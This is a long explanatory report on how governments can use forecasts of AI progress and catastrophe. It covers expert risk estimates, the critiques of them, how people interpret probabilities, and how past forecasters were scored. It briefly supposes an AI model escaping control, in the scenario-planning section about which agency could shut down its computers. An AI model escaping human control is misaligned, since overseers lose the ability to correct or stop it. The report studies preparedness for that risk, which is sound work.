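Estimates of AI risk can fall on either side of a threshold depending on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert surveyed gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk would exceed 5% once the chance of rapid progress exceeded 37.5%. An official with a threshold of 5% would therefore need an estimate of how likely rapid progress is, as well as the two risk estimates.

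The cost–loss rule minimises the average loss over many decisions, which limits its use for catastrophes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes one day in 30, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. Users who want the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the harmless days. Users who want to limit the damage in an unusually bad month should accept them on about 23%. A government can't average an AI catastrophe over many months, so it may reasonably act at a probability somewhat below the rule's threshold.

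### The case against probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They don't object to companies or private individuals using such estimates. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with a number the forecaster can't explain. In their view, a probability can be justified to a sceptic only by past cases, a reliable model, or the forecaster's own judgement.

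Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*. Forecasters of extinction by AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which takes its title from slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, also finds no close analogies. It reports expert guesses from 0% to almost 100% and declines to add a prediction of its own.

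This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller harms. Cyberattacks have a long record, so someone estimating the chance of a billion-dollar AI-assisted attack can start from past attacks.

A reliable model can replace past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI risk depends on technology and governance, and that nobody has laws for these comparable to the physics of impacts.

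The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, replied to the two authors with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and cites its own models of when this will happen and how large a jump in ability will follow. Anyone can check the models' early steps against new AI systems. But an official who knew the correct date for self-improving AI still would not know how likely such AI is to kill people, so the objection weakens AI risk estimates more than AI timelines.

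That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The written explanations contained much speculation and no quantitative models of how powerful AI might go wrong.

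Risk scientists are more willing to accept probabilities based on judgement. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they often treat a probability as a statement of the assessor's own uncertainty and compare it with a familiar event. "Between 25% and 50%" means the assessor considers an outcome at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip. An official can use such a statement if the forecaster also explains how weak the evidence is. American intelligence analysts already have to do this when they separate likelihood from confidence. Reporting a guess clearly still doesn't fully meet the demand for justification.

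### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record is no reason to trust a probability of extinction by AI that the forecaster can't explain. Predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and they think extinction by AI is just as far removed from the questions on which forecasters have records.

They also argue mathematically that scores barely reflect overestimates of very small risks. Imagine two forecasters with perfect knowledge, except that one never gives a probability below 1% and so overstates every very small risk, perhaps by a factor of thousands. The two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The floor affects only one question in a hundred, and only slightly changes the score on each. If the floor is ε, the average gap under the logarithmic scoring rule,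 a common way to grade forecasts, is around ε², far smaller than the differences luck produces. Detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, which is 100 million for a floor of 1%. Under the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. In an even simpler check, a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If none of them happens, the forecaster has probably overstated the risk, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if 1% were right. Researchers can therefore identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but they still can't tell whether a forecaster who is good at other rare risks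 is good at this one.

The evidence so far supports the critics on that point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' views on existential risk and their accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and the logarithmic scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. They deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That is a political principle, and someone who considers extinction much worse than lost innovation could reasonably place the burden elsewhere. A reader also noted that their claim that restricting AI development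 would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast without a tested basis.

### Why some researchers want numbers anyway

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, defended attaching probabilities to AI forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that officials who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. Under the cost–loss rule, a government that declines a safeguard costing 10 against a loss of 200 is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 5%, unless it has other reasons to refuse. This doesn't make a forecaster's guess more accurate than the government's.

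Karger's better argument is that numbers help people find out where they disagree. In a follow-up study, the institute brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had barely changed their estimates. But both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was about timing, which people could easily have missed without the numbers.

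The study also tested whether nearer-term questions could settle the dispute, by having participants say how various events by 2030 would change their estimates. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. Officials therefore can't expect to learn from a few years of evidence which group to believe about extinction.

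The two camps largely agree that nearer questions are still valuable in their own right. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of test scores or economic effects, although they warn that a precise question may miss what officials care about. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. Narayanan also co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the institute's panel. The panel tells its members in advance exactly how it will judge each question and pays them partly by accuracy.

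Karger compares this work with surveys of inflation expectations. In the United States, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has covered inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and Federal Reserve researchers track how the answers change. AI surveys could give governments a similar series. The institute began building one with *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which it repeated a question for the first time, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

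The comparison also shows the limits of such surveys. The rise in inflation in 2021 surprised most people who track it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that households, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's own policymakers made errors about three times as large in 2020–24 as before the pandemic. They learned of their errors quickly because the government publishes inflation figures every month. A survey on extinction would show how opinion is changing but could never show whether that opinion was right.

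Karger also concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from people, and that officials who receive a bare number from a crowd want to know the reasons behind it. The wording of questions causes problems too. In the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post by titotal about the institute's panel, one reader argued that a baseline scenario was already more optimistic about AI progress than an earlier expert survey, which made the panel's answers hard to interpret.

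### Planning with rough probabilities, or none

Some researchers would keep probabilities but make them coarse. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. The bands can be as wide as a factor of ten, and giving one is more honest than giving a single figure. But the range of 1% to 10% in the example above is one of these bands, and it left the official undecided about the safeguard that cost 10.

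Others prefer to plan without probabilities. In *decision-making under deep uncertainty*, planners look for measures that work acceptably in many possible futures instead of the best measure for the most likely one. The British government's experience shows why, since it ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 but didn't plan for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They wrote 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentrated power, and biological and cyber threats. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they varied the scenarios systematically, for example by whether anyone intended the harm. For each one they asked which government abilities would help, whether officials could improvise them in time and whether anything could replace them.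 Officials don't need a forecast to work out which agency would be in charge if an AI model escaped, or whether that agency could legally shut down the computers involved.

In a small trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The ranking is provisional because the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, mostly by its own judgement. If it holds, governments could start on this work without agreeing on how likely a crisis is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour general resilience and do not try to quantify probabilities.

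Forecasts without stated probabilities still carry implicit ones. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that counting every scenario equally is "a stance and not neutrality", because the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting. An American set of 15 disaster scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities that planners drew from it. An official who receives unweighted scenarios, such as the OECD's four for AI, can also plan for the most convenient one. These methods also rank measures without showing how much to spend on them. They work well for cheap safeguards like the first in the table, which is worth buying at any probability between 1% and 10%. But a government considering a costly measure, such as halting the development of a model, needs to ask how likely the harm is.

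### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a hurricane forecast, an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because the people who build and regulate AI can respond to it. An official forecast that a rival country will have AGI by 2028 might persuade a government to drop safety rules and speed up its own companies, which would bring the date closer. A warning of catastrophe might prompt a safeguard that prevents it. Some of the institute's panel members expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose such protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

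Some forecasts are about what their readers will do. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An investor can treat this like any other forecast, but the official who would sign the order mainly learns from it what other people expect.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought probabilities of AI catastrophe were useless because they had no baseline. Climate scientists can estimate what will happen without new policies and compare it with what will happen if governments cut emissions. The reader thought this was impossible for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway in order to sell them. That is a real difficulty, but a forecaster can specify a baseline, such as "if current law stays in force and companies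 keep their published safety policies". US Medicare projections do this by assuming that current law will continue, even if the Chief Actuary doubts it.

When a safeguard would remove only part of a risk, officials need two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. Suppose a safeguard costing 10 would lower the chance of losing 200 from 6% to 2%. It would reduce the expected loss by 8, so it is not worth buying. The simple rule would seem to favour buying it because 6% is above the 5% threshold (10/200), but that threshold assumes that the safeguard removes the whole risk.

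Forecasters have begun to produce conditional estimates of this general kind, such as the panel's separate figures for slow and rapid progress. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how society would be affected if AI achieved various results on tests of its research ability. Most of these conditions concern what AI will be able to do, but officials would learn more from estimates conditional on their own choices.

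Stating the condition also allows the forecast to be scored fairly. If a forecaster warns of a 6% risk, the government adopts a safeguard and nothing happens, critics may call the warning a false alarm. If the forecaster wrote "6% without the safeguard, 2% with it", only the 2% can be scored, because the safeguard was adopted.

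## How people read probabilities, ranges and declared interests

A probability helps officials only if they understand it roughly as the forecaster meant it. Psychologists have tested how people interpret forecasts by randomly assigning them to see different versions of the same forecast and comparing their responses. Most participants have been members of the public, but a few experiments used military officers, civilian officials and intelligence analysts.

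### Words and numbers

The largest experiment concerned the likelihood terms of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Budescu and three colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, one of which called more frequent heat waves "very likely", and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group could look up the IPCC's definitions in a table, while the other saw the definition inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

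In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped in all the languages, and it made speakers of different languages agree more about what the words meant. Even so, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues report in *Verbal probabilities* that only about 40% of best estimates fell within the IPCC's range when the numbers were in the sentence, compared with 27% when they were in a separate table. They suspected that the IPCC's overlapping ranges were partly to blame, since a reader can easily assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

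Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose probability ranges meet but don't overlap. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Some saw only the words, some could click on a link to the scale, some could hover over a word to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets. Fewer than half of those with the link opened it, and those who did opened it for only two of the eight sentences on average.

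In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), 1,202 Canadians and Americans saw the NATO scale and then read an invented report about 1,000 displaced civilians. In the report, an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive or, in another version, die. The experiment also included a version with only the numbers. The table gives the share of best estimates that fell within the official range.

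| What participants read | American scale | NATO scale |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | Not tested |
| Words, with the scale shown separately | 64% | 40% |
| Words that show the range under the mouse | 65% | Not tested |
| Words and range together | 82% | 69% |
| Range only | Not tested | 69% |

The words alone conveyed very little in the second experiment. The median estimate was at or near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", and 37% of the people who read only words gave an answer between 49% and 51%. Many of them probably meant that they didn't know. The phrase "half of these civilians" may also have suggested 50% to them, though the versions with numbers contained the same phrase and only 9% and 6% of their readers gave that answer.

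Even with a range such as "60%–90%" in front of them, almost a third of people gave a best estimate outside it. Some of this was presumably carelessness, since about a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate outside limits they had set themselves. These experiments also mainly test whether people can repeat a number back. Someone who answers "75%" after reading "60%–90%" counts as having understood it, even if they couldn't use it to make a decision.

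Adding a word to the number did not help, and it can do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a medical study in which patient information described a side effect as either "common (up to 1 in 10)" or just "up to 1 in 10". People overestimated the risk in both cases, but much more when they saw the word.

Words used to express probability can also imply advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that words convey a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. This is a strong argument for using numbers when a forecaster wants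 to leave the decision to the official. The same applies to AI risk estimates, since "a small but real chance of catastrophe" and "catastrophe is very unlikely" may both describe a 2% probability.

Another possible remedy is to define probability terms as people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well various percentages matched each term, built a scale from the answers, and checked it against the answers of 27 British analysts. The new scale matched 79% of the British judgements, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most terms, the British analysts were closer to the American scale than to their own.

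The samples were very small, and the method worked less well elsewhere. Ho and colleagues built a similar scale for climate terms from American answers, and it matched under half of British and Australian answers. One version also defined "likely" as 40% to 75%, so a forecaster could call an event "likely" while thinking it would probably not happen. Printing the numbers is simpler than finding a scale that suits everyone.

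Dhami and Mandel (2021) report in *Words or numbers?* that virtually all intelligence organisations chose standardised words over numerical probabilities after the intelligence failure over Iraq. One Canadian unit printed numbers from 2004 to 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Its head reported that analysts disliked the practice at first, partly because the numbers looked like scientific measurements, but got used to it and paid more attention to their judgements.

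### When the readers are officials

One worry about numbers is that they look too scientific, so an official who reads "65%" might trust it more than "likely" and act too quickly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 people in two American military education programmes, mostly officers around the rank of colonel, along with civilian officials.

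The main group of 208 read three invented cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces abroad. Half saw the probabilities in words and half saw percentages. They rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. The other 199 people read only the hostage case. Among them, average support for the raid fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the main group, numbers also made people more willing to wait, but their effect on support for acting was close to zero overall and could easily have been chance. The researchers did not find the pattern that critics had feared. Officials who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their decisions, but that difference could also have been chance.

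The hostage case suggests one reason why numbers might make people more careful. Analysts thought there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. The chance of success is therefore 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. An official who reads "likely" and "very likely" can't do that multiplication and may think the odds are good. Some of the effect may also come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. They turned "likely" into 65%, while participants in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues thought it meant about 75%, so the numbers may have made the odds look worse. Friedman and colleagues point out that more caution isn't always better, because sometimes the right decision is to act on incomplete information.

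Percentages did make officials less accurate when they made the estimates themselves. The main group answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave estimates further from 50% than those who chose among seven terms, and their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, were about 14% worse. The gap shrank under other ways of converting the words into numbers and disappeared among the better-performing half of participants. The result mostly applies to careless estimators, who may well include officials asked for a quick number.

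Officials are also generally overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Those who answered in words instead of percentages did no better, since nearly a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Most questions were about present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident on the 2,546 forecasts.

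In another test, Friedman asked half the participants for the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, because people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. An official who asks only "How likely is AGI by 2030?" will therefore tend to get too high an answer. The official could gauge the size of the problem by asking somebody else how likely it is that AGI will *not* arrive by 2030.

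Friedman also found that a short warning about overconfidence improved people's estimates somewhat. Before answering, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a chart of those participants' results. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for people who hadn't seen the warning (lower is better). That is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and officials may do better when they have weeks and a staff.

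### Ranges and trust

Many experts fear that people will trust a figure less once they hear how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website. The experiments added uncertainty to short news texts on subjects including climate change and immigration, either as a numerical range or in words. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower reduced it more. People's prior opinions affected how far they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

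Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in several countries in their first study. A range made people trust the number slightly less but had no effect on their trust in its source. The result was similar for estimates of future COVID-19 figures, which are closer to a forecast. The published version of the paper also mentions an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing future deaths given as a range than after seeing a single number. A range may therefore reduce trust slightly, by an amount that probably depends on the subject and the politics around it.

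A forecaster's credibility also depends on whether the event happens. Collins and Mandel found that when an event given a low probability happened anyway, people judged the forecaster more kindly if the forecast had used numbers rather than words. When the event didn't happen, they preferred the forecaster who had used words. The format made no difference at high probabilities. An AI risk forecaster who gives a low probability in numbers is therefore judged less harshly when wrong but gets less credit when right.

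Whether a forecast improves people's decisions matters more than whether they trust it. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had volunteers play the manager of a road maintenance company, who decided each simulated night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Some volunteers saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability salted more often when it was worth doing and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecasts more, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts became less accurate. Some volunteers received advice on whether to salt, much like an official warning, so the experiment fairly compares giving probabilities with the usual alternative.

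Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, reviewed research on how people use probabilistic forecasts for the German weather service and concluded that people can use probabilities if forecasters present them clearly. They also report an earlier survey that asked German emergency managers when they would start preparing for a storm. About 30% would start at a probability of 50% and about 35% would wait for 70%, so a single warning can't suit both groups. But the survey described an imaginary case, and Fundel and colleagues warn that people often behave differently in practice.

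### Declared interests

Readers who learn that a forecaster has a stake in the outcome should discount the forecast. The actuaries' disclosure rules rely on readers doing this, but readers have trouble deciding how much to discount.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told some of the students they advised about this incentive.

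The results in rounded averages were:

| Adviser's pay depends on | Adviser suggests | Guesser says |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than cancelled the extra discount. The advisers earned more and the guessers less than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned.

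Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The physicians trusted trials less when a drug company had paid for them. Disclosure is meant to prompt this caution, but the physicians marked down well-designed trials as well as poor ones. An official who distrusts everything from AI companies would make the same mistake and disregard some of the best-informed forecasts available.

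Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but were more likely to follow the advice, because refusing it would have suggested that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Legislators usually have the last two advantages, because they hear a witness in public and vote weeks or months later. A committee could also arrange for disclosure by someone else by having its staff announce the witness's financial interests.

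Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who had to disclose conflicts, and who could choose to avoid them, often did so in order to have nothing to disclose. A think tank can turn down a company's money, but an employee whose savings are in company shares has much less choice. In later experiments (2019), Sah found that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of a professional duty to put the client first. AI forecasters have no profession with such a duty, so the actuaries' rule may work less well if governments copy only the disclosure.

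The guessers in the coin experiment knew which way the adviser wanted to push them, but officials often don't. An employee of an AI company might exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive, to impress investors, or play down its dangers, to avoid regulation. A senator who hears "I own shares in the company" doesn't know which way to correct the forecast, let alone by how much. A second forecast from somebody without that interest would be more useful than the disclosure.

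### From tomorrow's rain to an event years away

The findings on verbal and numerical probabilities probably apply to AI forecasts too. People misread "likely" before they know the outcome, so it makes little difference whether the event is forecast for tomorrow or for ten years from now.

But the experiments provide little evidence about how people read very small probabilities. The lowest range in the NATO test was 10% to 40%, and the lowest in the American one was 5% to 20%. Many estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are well below both ranges, so we can't infer from these results whether an official would treat 0.4% differently from 3%.

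The benefits of weather probabilities are harder to transfer to AI forecasts. Joslyn and LeClerc's volunteers faced a long series of similar nights and could learn how far to rely on a 30% forecast. An official who receives a forecast of AGI has no such series to learn from. Even the German weather service considers its probabilities reliable only for events that happen at a given place on at least about one day a year, because checks on rarer events give unstable results.

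Ranges in AI forecasts are also much wider than those in the trust experiments. A news story might give unemployment to within a fraction of a percentage point, while an honest range for AGI could run from 2027 to 2050. Readers may conclude from such a wide range that the forecaster knows nothing. That would be unfair, since the range still implies a low probability of AGI next year, but no one has shown that readers wouldn't draw that conclusion.

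Researchers have begun to test how the public responds to AI forecasts. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of American adults, about 2,400 people in all, that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining. Voters may therefore react much less to an AI timeline than forecasters hope or fear. Officials might react differently, because they have to draw up budgets and laws for particular years.

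The best-known experiments on officials used military and foreign-policy questions, and there seems to be no published experiment in which policymakers read AI timelines or risk estimates. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Friedman's surveys were part of officers' courses and gave participants personal feedback on their biases, and more than 90% of most classes took part. A school for civil servants could tell half a class that "AGI is likely by 2035" and the other half that "there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, with low confidence", then ask both what they would do next.

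## How past forecasts turned out

Officials can better judge whether to believe a forecast by checking how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out. Weather services have done this for decades. Intelligence agencies and pension actuaries have more limited records. AI forecasters have only a few years of results, mostly from predictions of how well AI systems would do on tests.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

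The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened, that forecast would score (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. A 70% forecast would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49.

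A set of forecasts is more informative than a single one. Suppose three forecasters each give the chance of rain on ten days. Ada says 40% every day. Ben says 80% on five of the days and 10% on the rest. Cleo says 100% on the same five days as Ben and 0% on the rest. It rains on four of the five days when Ben says 80% and Cleo says 100%, and on no others.

| Forecaster | Sum of squared differences | Brier score |
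|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16 = 2.40 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Cleo | 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.10 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 40% of the days she gave a 40% chance, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. Ben is slightly miscalibrated, because it never rained when he said 10%, but he scores much better because he can tell wet days from dry ones. Cleo knows exactly as much as Ben but scores worse because of overconfidence.

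Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so forecasters compare them with the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the normal frequency, as Ada did. Ben's score is 65% lower than hers.

Ten forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, exactly seven will happen only 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time.

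Evaluators can check ranges by counting how often outcomes fall inside them. Ranges stated at 80% should contain about eight outcomes in ten. Forecasters can cheat this test by giving absurdly wide ranges most of the time, so a good score also penalizes the distance between the stated values and the outcome. Murphy and colleagues ask members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for a low value, which the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value, which it has a 75% chance of falling below. The outcome should land between them half the time. The penalty is 0.75 for each point the low value is above the outcome, or 0.25 for each point it is below. For the high value, these penalties are reversed. A forecaster who answers "40 to 70" gets a total penalty of 7.5 if the outcome is 60 and 31.5 if it is 94. One who answers "0 to 100" gets 25 in both cases.

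### Weather

When the US Weather Bureau's forecasters practised giving rain probabilities in 1965–66, they gave high probabilities too often. Ten years later, this problem had largely disappeared. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked several years of rain forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained over nearly the whole scale. They also had forecasters give temperature ranges meant to contain the actual temperature 75% of the time, and the ranges did so roughly 75% of the time.

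Weather forecasts have also become more accurate. The radius of the National Hurricane Center's forecast cone at three days ahead fell from about 170 nautical miles in 2008 to 95 in 2026. Each radius is based on the errors of the previous five years, so three-day storm-track errors have fallen by almost half. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day of useful range per decade.

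Weather forecasters learn the result within days, then face a similar question again, so they can correct a habit of saying 90% when 80% would be right before it does much damage. People who forecast AGI can't correct their habits this way because they don't get quick, repeated feedback.

### Intelligence and pensions

Intelligence agencies seldom publish enough for outsiders to score their forecasts. One exception is a Canadian unit that printed numerical probabilities beside its likelihood terms. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, the unit's former head, compared 1,514 of the unit's forecasts with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, such as giving a 75% chance to events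 that happen more often than that. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because analysts hedge where a mistake would be most embarrassing.

Friedman found the opposite among officials, who were overconfident. But the officials answered a questionnaire in minutes, while the analysts had time, colleagues and an editor. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and it is easy to do well by predicting that a stable government will stay in power. Mandel and Barnes partly addressed this by separating easy forecasts from hard ones. Most of the forecasts looked ahead by months rather than decades, so the study is good evidence of how well analysts can forecast a coup next year, but weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast AI in 2040.

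Pension actuaries forecast decades ahead. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Konstantin Kashin, Gary King and Samir Soneji, 2015) compared the agency's projections since the 1980s with the outcomes. The errors were roughly balanced until 2000. After that, most of them made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be, and the agency's low-cost and high-cost projections became a less reliable guide to the uncertainty. In a companion article, the three researchers suggested that the actuaries had worked so hard to resist political pressure that they were also slow to respond when retirees began to live longer than expected. They wanted every annual report to evaluate all earlier forecasts and explain the mistakes.

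The agency's actuaries rejected the charge of bias. They attributed much of the error to the 2007–2009 recession, which few forecasters had foreseen, and said they already published their methods. The projected date for the trust funds to run out partly supports the actuaries. It moved from 2041 in the 2008 report to 2033 in the 2012 report, then stayed between 2033 and 2035 in every report up to 2025. A steady bias should have kept moving it earlier. Still, the debate about bias could start only because outsiders had collected and scored the old projections.

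### What AI forecasters got wrong, and in which direction

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Four of the 38 concerned AI test results. The table shows the probabilities that each of the tournament's two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
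| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

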